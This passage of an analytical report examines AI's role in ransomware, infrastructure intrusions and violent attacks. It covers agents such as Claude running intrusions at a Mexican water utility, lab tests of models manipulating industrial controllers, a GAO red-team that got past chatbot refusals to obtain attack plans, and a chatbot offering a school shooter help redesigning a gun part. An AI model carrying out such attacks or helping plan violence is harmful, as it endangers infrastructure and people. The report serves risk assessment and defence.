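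The evidence that a model did the work is fairly strong. Sysdig captured more than 600 pieces of code, many with comments explaining why each target was worth attacking. People seldom write such comments in throwaway commands. When a login failed, the agent took 31 seconds to work out the likely cause and send a corrected 15-line script. It also understood ordinary text that someone had planted on the first machine. The planted text suggests that the entry point was a decoy, which would explain how Sysdig could record so much.

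The attack was incompetent as extortion because the agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so nobody could have unlocked the records even if the victim had paid. The agent claimed in its code that it had copied the data elsewhere first, but Sysdig found no evidence of that. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from memory. The address is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and it could belong to the attacker or to a stranger who collects whatever people send there by mistake.

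Clark later clarified that a person had set up the operation and its servers, according to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* adds that this person also chose the victim and supplied the first passwords. So the operator set the goal and delegated the technical work to the agent. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel thinks that the operator was distinctly unskilled, according to Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026). If so, the agent got someone with little skill into a company's database, but that person failed to notice that the scheme couldn't earn anything.

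A few days later the operator, or the agent, corrected the worst mistake by using new software, ENCFORGE, which encrypts files in a way that lets the attacker recover the key, according to SC Media's *JADEPUFFER agentic ransomware returns, targets AI assets with ENCFORGE payload*. ENCFORGE looked for about 180 types of file, mainly AI models and training data, and the attacker threatened in the ransom note to delete the key after seven days. Sysdig estimates that rebuilding a typical company's customised model costs $75,000 to $500,000, which is probably the most that a sensible victim would pay. The attacker stole no files this time and had no known site for publishing stolen files, so a victim with good backups could ignore the threat.

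### An attack on British schools

A more ordinary gang seems to have used AI in a case that Bitdefender, another security company, investigated in autumn 2026. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into a UK school, then linked its network to those of other schools and spread to them. Baciu argues in *3AM Hits European Schools* that a person chose each task while an AI agent handled the retries.

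The argument that a model wrote the commands rests mainly on timing. In nine retries, the attacker tried again after 40 to 101 seconds, whether they had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite. Moving to a new task took minutes, about as long as someone would need to read the results and decide what to do. The commands also contained errors typical of a model writing from memory, such as the wrong login method for a backup program. But Bitdefender never saw the attacker's own machine, so it can't tell which model the attacker used, or whether a person was copying text to and from it.

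### Counts of extortion

These are a few cases among thousands. Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms group Orange, tracks extortion incidents around the world. Its recent totals appeared in a *Financial Times* analysis, which the Romanian newspaper Adevărul covered in *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*. The figures below for earlier years come from Orange Cyberdefense's own chart.

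| Period | Victims | Change on the year before | Active groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,497 | – | 33 |
| 2021 | 2,268 | +51% | 51 |
| 2022 | 2,169 | −4% | 41 |
| 2023 | 4,092 | +89% | 57 |
| 2024 | 4,478 | +9% | 76 |
| 2025 | about 7,100 | +59% | 114 |
| January to September 2026 | about 7,500 | – | – |

Charl van der Walt, head of security research at Orange Cyberdefense, said that AI played no part in some of these attacks and that none of the incidents his team analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI. In *SA firms urged to prep for more autonomous AI-driven orchestrated attacks* (Tredger, 2026), Andre den Hond of the security company Arctic Wolf said that real attacks had shown that AI can run such operations, but that it was not yet the dominant way of running ransomware.

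The steep rise since 2024 coincides with the arrival of capable AI agents, which probably contributed at least a little. But the largest jump came in 2023, before criminals had useful agents, and the 2021 jump came before ChatGPT. Another explanation, which BetaNews' *Cybercrime landscape fragments as new groups emerge* attributes to Orange, is that criminals increasingly sell each other access, software and infrastructure, which has drastically lowered the cost of starting out. To attribute part of the rise to AI, researchers would need a baseline, perhaps from comparing gangs that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't, but nobody seems to have done this.

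The counts also leave out some attacks. Orange's chart counts the victims that gangs name on their "leak sites", where they publish stolen data, and gangs mostly name the victims who refuse to pay. If gangs attack 100 companies each year and the number that refuse to pay rises from 50 to 70, the count rises by 40% although the number of attacks hasn't changed.

Other counts give different figures for the rise. Bitdefender, which also relies on leak sites, counted 4,641 victims in the first half of 2026, only 5.9% more than a year earlier, according to Clubic's *Ransomware : la France entre dans le top 6 mondial*. For France, Orange reported a 54% increase in victims in 2025. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI recorded a fall in ransomware attacks, from 141 in 2024 to 128 in 2025, partly because of police operations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *France's Cybersecurity Agency Reports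 Ransomware Attack Drop in 2025*. Orange and ANSSI used different methods and probably slightly different periods. ANSSI also examined 460 possible data leaks and confirmed only 42% as real compromises. The others were criminals' false claims or old data.

### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware

In April 2025, researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security published a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). It examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and linked 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" groups. In the paper's summary, this became a claim that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

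The researchers labelled certain gangs as AI users and counted every attack by those gangs, without checking whether each attack used AI. The 2,272 attacks are exactly the total for eight gangs, including 815 by LockBit. If the LockBit label were wrong, the share of attacks counted as using AI would fall from 81% to 52%.

The paper gives little evidence for some of its labels. For Akira, with 314 attacks, it cites a web page's claim that the gang was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a year after the study period ended. For LockBit and three other gangs, it cites general US government advisories. FunkSec is the only gang whose ransomware is called AI-powered in the title of the cited source, and it carried out 74 attacks, or 2.6% of the total. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

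Other outlets repeated the figure as fact. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that criminals were deploying AI agents to run ransomware campaigns by themselves, and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Then the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper almost complete nonsense, and Marcus Hutchins, who helped to stop WannaCry, mocked its methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT removed the paper from its website and said it was preparing a revised version, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, which had a commercial interest in the subject.

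Beaumont was right about the number but overstated the opposite case. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". He based this on investigators' finding that break-ins start with stolen passwords and unpatched devices. AI can help attackers exploit both, as the firewall campaign showed, and JadePuffer is a later counterexample to his claim.

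### Payment, trust and laundering

Even if AI made every break-in effortless, ransomware gangs would still depend on other people's decisions. The victim has to decide to pay, which an organisation with good backups may never do. Victims also want some assurance that paying will work. A gang that reliably hands over keys has a reputation to protect, but a newcomer with an AI agent has no track record, and a case like JadePuffer gives victims good reason to doubt its promises. Careless agents could therefore hurt other gangs too, by making victims less willing to pay. Criminals also need to trust each other, and ANSSI believes that Operation Endgame, a large police operation, damaged that trust.

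Laundering also limits ransomware gangs, as it does scam gangs. Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world’s first AI-ransomware attack needed a human* suggests that one person with AI agents could in theory run hundreds or thousands of campaigns at once. The bargaining and laundering would have to expand to match. If an attack takes a gang 40 hours for the break-in and 20 hours for everything afterwards, AI that removed the whole 40 hours would let the gang attack three times as many victims, which is a large gain but far less than a thousandfold.

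Gangs can get around some of these limits by combining AI with an existing criminal business. The 3AM affiliate in the schools case seems to have used an agent for tedious technical work and an established group's ransomware and name for the extortion.

### Small victims

The limits also look weaker for small victims. Suppose Brackwater Tiles, the invented manufacturer, would pay a $20,000 ransom one time in ten. An attack on it would bring in $2,000 on average, less than the $4,000 that 40 hours of a skilled hacker's time would cost at $100 an hour. If an agent does the work for $170 and needs two hours of supervision at the same rate, the attack costs $370. Ten hours of bargaining and laundering would raise the cost to $1,370, which still leaves an average profit of $630.

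Orange found that businesses with fewer than 250 employees suffer two thirds of attacks, and Kaiser said that small and medium-sized firms are now four times as likely to be attacked as larger ones. Neither figure shows that AI is the reason, since small firms also tend to have weaker defences.

Hutchins expects most criminals to choose the cheapest method, and told the *Financial Times* that they won't pay for unknown flaws if phishing gets them in for free. Cheap AI agents suit that preference. Some of the small companies these agents attack will lose data without the criminal earning anything, as JadePuffer's first victim did, so the damage could grow even if ransom income does not.

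## Attacks on water, power and other infrastructure

Ransomware gangs can close a factory by locking its office computers, usually without damaging the machines on the factory floor. An attacker who wants to flood a street or cut off a town's power has to reach operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. AI already helps attackers a great deal with breaking into office networks, but it is less clear how much it helps them attack OT.

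### How a plant differs from an office

Suppose Brackwater Tiles, the invented manufacturer, fires its tiles in a gas kiln. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, runs the kiln by repeatedly reading the temperature from a sensor, comparing it with the target and adjusting the burners. Staff monitor and control the kiln through supervisory software, known as SCADA. A separate safety system shuts off the gas if the kiln gets too hot, whatever the controller is doing.

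An intruder who has taken over the accounts clerk's computer can't control the kiln yet. They first have to find and cross a connection between the office network and the OT network, which a careful company limits to a few guarded gateways. Then they have to send the controller a command it accepts, which has been easy for years, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026).

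Making the command do lasting damage is much harder. As Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *PLCBench*, the value the intruder changes may be unrelated to the process, the controller's own program may overwrite it, or the change may be too small to keep the equipment in a harmful state. If the intruder raised the target temperature at Brackwater, the safety system might shut down the kiln, and the company would lose a batch of tiles.

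The intruder needs to understand the physical process. The security company Kaspersky's review of the second quarter of 2026 describes a case in which someone changed the valve settings in an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The intruder had to know that liquid carbon dioxide would destroy the compressors, which most hackers would never learn. The same review describes ZionSiphon, malware that targeted Israeli water treatment plants but deleted itself because of a mistake in its code. Even without the mistake it would have failed, because the function meant to raise chlorine levels only added text to a file.

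An unskilled attacker may be able to interrupt a service briefly, but destroying equipment or keeping a service down for days usually takes an engineer's knowledge. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected data, so even a failed attack might stop a plant, according to Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026). Plants are also slow to fix known flaws, for reasons that include equipment that has to run continuously, old systems and few opportunities to test changes (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026).

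### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of data, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the work. Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine the intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos's report is dated 6 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*.

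Dragos analysed more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. According to *AI in the Breach*, the attacker had Claude plan the intrusion and write, test and run the tools, while GPT models processed the stolen data and produced structured summaries in Spanish. The main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules. Claude wrote all of it and kept improving it as parts failed. The program used publicly known techniques for tasks such as stealing passwords and moving between computers. Claude also built the software for controlling hacked machines remotely, and took it from a basic version to a professional one within two days.

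The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and had Claude explore it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, a program that passes data between the plant's equipment and the office. Nobody had told the model anything about industrial systems, but it recognised what the gateway was for and rated it an important target because it might lead to the plant's controls. It also noticed that a single password protected the login page.

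Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and made lists of likely passwords, some defaults and others based on the utility's details. It tried them automatically in large numbers, but none worked, because the utility had chosen its passwords reasonably well. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got past the gateway or saw any of the plant's equipment.

Dragos concluded that the models had contributed no new industrial technique. The models sped up the work and made the plant's systems more visible to an attacker who was already in the office network and had shown no meaningful knowledge of operational technology. Dragos also said its real-world investigations hadn't shown AI agents disrupting infrastructure on their own. This makes the report more credible, since Dragos sells industrial security and could easily have exaggerated that threat.

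Help Net Security goes too far in concluding that the model supplied the knowledge whose scarcity has kept attacks on industrial plants rare. Claude recognised a type of software from its name and documentation, whereas the person who wrecked the Israeli compressors knew how the machinery fails. The attempt ended long before the attacker would have needed to know anything about pumps or water pressure, so the case can't show whether Claude could have supplied that knowledge too. It does show that AI helped a thief who came for data notice the industrial system and try to get in, when they might otherwise have copied the files and left.

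It is unclear how much of this the attacker directed. Dragos says Claude identified the gateway and investigated ways in on its own, while Help Net Security says the attacker instructed it to attack. These accounts could both be true if Claude suggested the attack and the attacker approved it, which would put the attack at the supervised level.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

Attackers can skip the office network if a company has connected its controllers directly to the internet. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (19 August 2026), the National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency warned that unnamed attackers were looking for such controllers in the United States. Siemens S7 controllers are common in many industries, and the attackers were most interested in manufacturing, energy,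 water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

The attackers use internet scanning services to find controllers that run outdated software or have weak or no passwords. They then use AI-written scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, to read and change data in the controllers' memory. The agencies think the attackers are probably practising on particular controller models and studying the plants to prepare for later sabotage. The activity has mostly been reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks, according to George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI.

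TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* was more alarming, describing attacks on US infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale", although the agencies gave no count of victims.

The agencies say that AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time that attackers need, but they published no measurement. Part of the reduction comes from a free programming library that the scripts use to communicate with S7 controllers. A competent programmer could have written similar scripts without AI, though probably more slowly, and would have had more trouble adapting them to each model of controller. The attackers most likely to benefit from AI are therefore those who know little about industrial equipment or want to target many kinds of it.

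### Attacks where AI's part is small or unknown

Most of the damaging attacks on infrastructure in 2026 have no known link to AI. Attacks on US infrastructure increased after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February. US agencies have since tracked a group, which they believe is affiliated with Iran, that targets controllers in government facilities and in water and energy systems. The group installs the manufacturer's own configuration program and uses it to connect to controllers that companies have left open to the internet, without exploiting any software flaw. In some cases, it falsified the readings on operators' screens.

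In July, attackers hit the operational technology (OT) of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, and TechRadar reports signs of Iranian involvement. In the six months to October, water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states had disruptions, including flooding and loss of pressure, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). A British gas-turbine plant was also offline for four days. An opinion piece, the Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, blames Iranian hackers for the British shutdown and counts 12 affected states. No victim or investigator has publicly attributed these disruptions to AI.

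Attackers also exaggerate or play down what they did. In June, the Iran-linked group Handala published five gigabytes of data from the California Water Service and said that about 20,000 customers had lost water. It blamed the company's staff for the cut-off and claimed to have held back from sabotage, according to Combs, in *FBI working with private sector and US allies*. A group that had never reached the controls might make the same claims to look both powerful and restrained.

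In France, hackers manipulated supermarket refrigeration systems to spoil food and start fires, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The article describes no use of AI in this attack, which caused physical harm, whereas the attacker in Monterrey, Mexico, used two leading models and never got past a login page. The victims' passwords and exposed equipment probably mattered more than the attackers' software.

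These attacks form a rising baseline. If attackers using AI flood a pumping station next year, the flood alone won't show that AI made the difference, because other attackers have already done the same without it.

### Tests on industrial systems

AISI built a cyber range called Cooling Tower, a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview failed to finish it in April 2026, and so did GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, both models got stuck in the office IT part of the range, before reaching the control system. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts. The range had no defenders, as in AISI's other tests at the time.

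The US contractor Booz Allen built a more realistic test in its Virginia laboratory. Its mock factory had hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The AI models were given only the network's boundaries, with no engineering documents, and they met all eight of Booz Allen's objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it after a person approved the physical step.

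Firewalls and security software slowed the models down or flagged odd activity, but the models often found another route. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal commands, as a skilled engineer might. The test supports Dragos' conclusion that AI saves time without adding new techniques. However, moving a robotic arm is far simpler than sabotaging a chemical reactor, and Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, designed both the factory and the objectives.

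Zhou and colleagues tested the step that the Monterrey attacker never reached. They connected four commercial controllers to simulated physical processes, such as heating a liquid or keeping water tanks at the right level. They gave five AI models network access to a controller, a description of the process and a harmful goal, but not the controller's program or the communication protocol. Each model had up to an hour and 100 actions per attempt, and succeeded if it kept the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds.

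| How far the model got | Attempts, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's communication service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 |
| Pushed the process into a warning state | 115 |
| Kept it in the harmful state | 75 |

The models failed mostly at two points. In 98 attempts, they never learned to communicate with the controller. In another 62, they changed a relevant value but couldn't hold the process in the harmful state. One task required heating the liquid above 130°C, but a safety mechanism forced it to cool at 135°C, so turning up the heat alone didn't work. An intruder at Brackwater's kiln would face the same problem on a larger scale.

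GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of 48 attempts, and at least once with every combination of controller and process. The next best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, succeeded in 15. GPT-5.5 reached the goal in 38 of the 40 attempts in which it changed a relevant value, so it could apparently work out a simple process by trial and error. Real plants have more equipment and interlocking protections, and their staff may notice an attacker experimenting. But the results weaken the argument that such attacks require years in the industry, at least for processes as simple as a heated tank.

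In a separate comparison, Zhou and colleagues let the models see more of what was happening inside the process. Among those that changed a relevant value, the share that went on to reach the harmful goal rose from 44.2% to 64.0%. This makes the reading of data that US agencies observed on Siemens controllers more worrying, because an attacker who has studied a plant for months may give an AI model a better start than a newcomer could.

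AI is less reliable when the attacker needs an exploit for the controller itself. The security company Forescout used Claude to adapt a known exploit from one controller to a related one. The work took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $536, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. Claude pursued many false leads, and experts had to direct it to the right part of the code. When the researchers tried to extend the attack, they ruined the controller. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that they concluded criminals have easier options for now. The cost would not deter a state, but the need for experts still limits how many such attacks it can run at once.

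### Frenos' study of attack plans

In October 2026, the security company Frenos published results for ten unnamed models in 16,980 tests. Of these, 13,884 tested single decisions, 2,520 asked for a complete attack plan against an industrial system, and 576 were simulated runs. The success rates for complete plans differed greatly:

| Model | Workable plans |
|---|---|
| Three best commercial models | 92.9%, 91.9%, 89.5% |
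| Three other commercial models | 31.9%, 18.8%, 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Headlines about AI planning attacks on water plants "in 90% of attempts" describe only the three best models. According to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, Frenos told each model about the target, the access the attacker already had, the possible actions and the goal. The model then had to order the actions so that they reached the goal in a simulation. The test left out much of the work of a real attack, which is obtaining that information and access.

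Frenos acknowledges that some models left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have, and that the study doesn't show that AI can find targets or carry out attacks without a person. Frenos sells security to the industrial operators it is warning, so it gains if the risk looks high. Because it won't name some of the models, outsiders can't check their results or easily tell whether the weaker commercial models were bad at planning or were refusing to help.

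The best open-weight model scored less than half as much as the top three models but more than the other three commercial ones, so the study doesn't show that open-weight models are too weak to help. If the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured on its cyber tests also applies to industrial planning, an open-weight model could match the top three scores in the first half of 2027. But those tests covered office networks and general hacking skills, and industrial knowledge might spread faster or slower.

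### A $100 billion attack on the US grid

The tests so far concern one plant at a time, but the most feared attack on infrastructure would black out much of a country. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, estimates that around 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week for an attack to cause $100 billion in economic damage, the threshold for "catastrophic" on the Delphi survey's scale. That works out at about $143 of damage per person per day.

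GovAI estimates that a week without power for a hundred million people would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A rough check against the 2015 attack in Ukraine gives a similar answer. If the 225,000 affected customers lost power for six hours and each customer counts as one person, that attack caused 1.35 million person-hours without power. A hundred million people without power for a week would be 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as many.

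Attackers could try to cause a long blackout by physically damaging equipment that takes a long time to replace, or by triggering a cascade, in which the failure of some parts of the grid overloads others, and then stopping operators from restoring power. GovAI found no single technical obstacle to both methods that AI might suddenly remove. The limit appears to be the operational capacity to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

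GovAI therefore doubts that AI would add much risk of this particular attack. An AI model that let unskilled people carry it out would probably be more dangerous in other areas. The strongest states may be able to do it already, but they seem unwilling to try outside a war because the United States might retaliate. So GovAI thinks a $10 billion attack, which looks qualitatively easier, may be a more useful warning level for companies or governments deciding which AI capabilities should trigger safeguards.

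The $10 billion attack is still very large. At the same cost per person per day, it would leave ten million people without power for a week, which is more than 1,000 times the Ukrainian attack. Other researchers and companies have described attacks between these sizes:

| Scenario | People affected | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 (real) | 225,000 customers, for several hours | – |
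| Murray and colleagues, attack on part of the US grid | About 1 million customers | Billions of dollars |
| Centrii, attack on Texas grid batteries | Up to 30 million | $12 billion to $65 billion |
| Lloyd's, blackout in the north-eastern US | 93 million, in 15 states | Insurers alone could lose over $71 billion |
| GovAI | About 100 million, for a week | $100 billion |

In the scenario from Murray and colleagues, the attacker deliberately keeps the damage below the level that would bring unequivocal retaliation, which fits GovAI's point about deterrence. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, considered its blackout scenario possible but unlikely, rating it a one-in-200 event (Fortune, 2015). Centrii, which produced its own estimate, assesses the security of energy systems and would profit from the upgrades it recommends, according to Batteries International. In March 2026 a senior US energy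 official said that the threat to the grid was intensifying, although the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*).

### Whether teams of agents remove the limit

GovAI's argument depends on many attacks being hard to coordinate, but AI agents are now good at that kind of work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI programs could scan continuously for weaknesses and attack many targets at once. That prediction has partly come true, as one spying group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations.

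AI agents clearly make staff and money less of a limit on attackers. An operation rated OC5 on RAND's scale can cost up to $1 billion, while 100 attacks like GPT-6.2 Astra's on AISI's hardened network would cost about $17,000. Attackers also used to need specialists in each of the many kinds of equipment that power companies use, but in a test by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.5 misused all four controllers without being told how any of them worked.

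Timing is a harder problem, because an attacker who wants to black out a region has to keep enough footholds hidden until they can all be used at once. By contrast, a spy who breaks into 200 organisations and loses access to 100 still has data from the rest, even if the break-ins happen weeks apart. Suppose a plan needs control of 50 substations and an agent succeeds at 31% of them, the average success rate in Zhou and colleagues' test. The attacker would have to try about 160 substations. If each attempt has a 1% chance of discovery, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is about 20%. An agent that succeeds 79% of the time, as GPT-5.5 did, would need only about 63 attempts, which raises the chance of staying hidden to 53%. With 63 attempts at a 5% risk each, that chance falls to about 4%.

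These numbers are illustrative, and success rates from a laboratory where the agent already has access to the controller are too high for a real attack. The plan could also survive one discovery, since defenders might not realise that what they found was part of something larger. But stealth matters more here than in most crimes, and AI agents still generate a lot of activity that defenders can detect. The models in *AgentCyberRange* also missed hidden ways into networks. Better agents would be stealthier and miss fewer of these routes.

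After the blackout starts, the attacker has to keep the power off for a week while engineers try to restore it. That could mean responding to repairs across several states as they happen. AI agents might eventually do this faster than people, but nobody has published a test of it, and no attacker could practise on the real grid without revealing the plan.

Attackers can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing targets that resemble each other. Centrii estimates that compromising about 1,500 battery units, 5.4% of those on the Texas grid, could destabilise the grid. If many units share the same software, one method could work on all of them. The Minnesota attack reached 30 small water systems, so a group with some state backing can already attack dozens of similar, badly protected targets, with or without AI.

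GovAI's argument therefore seems right about a week-long national blackout, at least for now, though stealth and timing seem to be bigger obstacles than a shortage of skilled staff. It is much less reassuring about regional attacks, where an attacker needs access to fewer systems and would be satisfied with a few hours without power. US rules may also leave small sites exposed. In 2019 GAO, Congress's auditor, found that regulators had decided which power facilities must meet the full cybersecurity standards without assessing a coordinated attack on scattered sites. An attacker could hit many sites at once that are each too small to fall under the full rules, and AI agents make it easy to try them all.

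## Explosives, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

People who build bombs usually mean to hurt someone, unlike some who attack power companies. Since January 2025, investigators and reporters have found that several violent attackers consulted a chatbot beforehand. The attackers used kinds of weapons that people had used long before AI, so the baseline for what they could have done without it is high.

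### Attackers who asked a chatbot

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck full of fireworks outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the truck exploded. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that he had asked ChatGPT how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to get a phone without identifying himself. The local sheriff called the use of AI a "game changer", but TRT World's *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast* notes that officials didn't disclose ChatGPT's answers. The outcome doesn't suggest that they helped much. Fortune (2025) reported minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel, though the sheriff thought Livelsberger had planned something worse and the truck's steel sides had absorbed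 much of the force. A Special Forces soldier also knows more about explosives than most people, and Livelsberger could have found a fireworks shop with a search engine.

In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus died when his car bomb went off at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four other people. The FBI said that records from an AI chat program, which it didn't name, showed him researching how to make powerful explosions, according to NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025). In the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, prosecutors accused Daniel Park of supplying Bartkus by shipping and paying for large quantities of a chemical used in explosives. If the charge was right, Park's help was essential, but the information Bartkus sought from the chat program had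 been in print for decades.

In April 2026, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. He said ChatGPT had given the suspect "significant advice". OpenAI replied that the chatbot had answered questions with information from public sources and had not encouraged any crime, according to CBS News' *College students' killings latest case to rely on ChatGPT as evidence*. Both accounts could be true, since public information can still help someone who hasn't found it.

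The most detailed record comes from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where a teenager killed eight people in February 2026, six of them at a school. The attacker had talked to ChatGPT over about eight months about firearms, homemade explosives, suicide and fantasies of mass shootings, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026). When a homemade gun part failed, the chatbot suggested a likely cause and offered to help design a replacement. A search engine can't easily do this, because the user has to know what caused a fault before searching for a fix. The attacker already had a gun by then, so it is hard to say whether the advice affected the number of deaths. OpenAI had closed one of the attacker's accounts in June 2025 over scenarios of gun violence, but found a second one only after the shooting.

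### A covert test by Congress's auditor

In spring 2026 GAO covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to find out what a determined planner could get from a chatbot. Investigators used two of them, chosen at random, to plan a bombing meant to kill many people and the other two to plan an attack on the power grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Each platform at some point refused requests, suspended the account or otherwise blocked the investigators, but they got around these safeguards and obtained usable information from each one in under 12 hours.

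GAO then showed the results to experts, who confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The plans contained mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place and high walls that would have hidden the targets. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that GAO concluded the details "were not novel" but that AI had produced in hours what could have taken weeks or months.

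The main evidence of uplift here is the time saved, which GAO didn't measure. It ran four tests, one on each platform, and had no comparison in which investigators worked without AI. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance. Google said that its models had improved since, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that later model as safer than its predecessor when users ask for help with planning violence. The tests show that safeguards on leading chatbots were not enough to stop persistent people in early 2026. They are weaker evidence about bombings, because the investigators never had to collect materials unnoticed or build anything.

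Organised groups have more time and people for the practical work. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram and Islamic State West Africa Province, two jihadist groups in and around Nigeria. The groups had special units and internal training for AI and used it to plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons and design explosive devices, according to ADF Magazine. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists conventional weapons development among the seven kinds of misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

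Terrorism researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, accepts that AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient but finds limited evidence that it greatly improves terrorists' capabilities. Broekaret and Clarke argue more generally that analysts have been too quick to assume that new tactics made possible by technology will transform terrorism. Juelich's interviews are evidence against the idea that terrorists barely use these tools. But both groups were building bombs before chatbots existed, and former members' recollections can't show how many more of the bombs worked once the groups used AI. To learn that, researchers would have to compare the groups' rates of failed devices before and after.

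### Aum Shinrikyo and the limits of chemical weapons

Chemical weapons poison people, in some cases with nerve agents, which disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles. An offender needs ingredients that governments control, equipment that can withstand dangerous reactions, and enough skill to make the poison without being killed by it. They also have to spread it effectively and keep the project hidden for months or years. Advice can help with the skill and, to some extent, the planning.

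The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best historical test of what a group can do with money, expertise and time. It had tens of millions of dollars, trained chemists and several years in which the police largely left it alone. It built a plant to make the nerve agent sarin by the tonne, but the plant leaked, had accidents and never worked at that scale. The cult killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people at the time and injuring thousands. Its chemists had made that batch in a hurry because the leaders expected a police raid. The sarin was impure, and the cult released it crudely.

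A month later Timothy McVeigh, helped by one main accomplice, killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Someone who only wanted to kill as many people as possible would have done better with ordinary explosives.

Aum's failure can support either side of the argument about AI. The cult was not short of materials, and its chemists might have solved more of their problems with daily expert advice. But a chatbot would not have removed the fear of a raid or made the leaders more patient. Aum's chemists could also have judged whether the advice made sense, which a group without chemists could not do.

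### What developers have measured in chemistry

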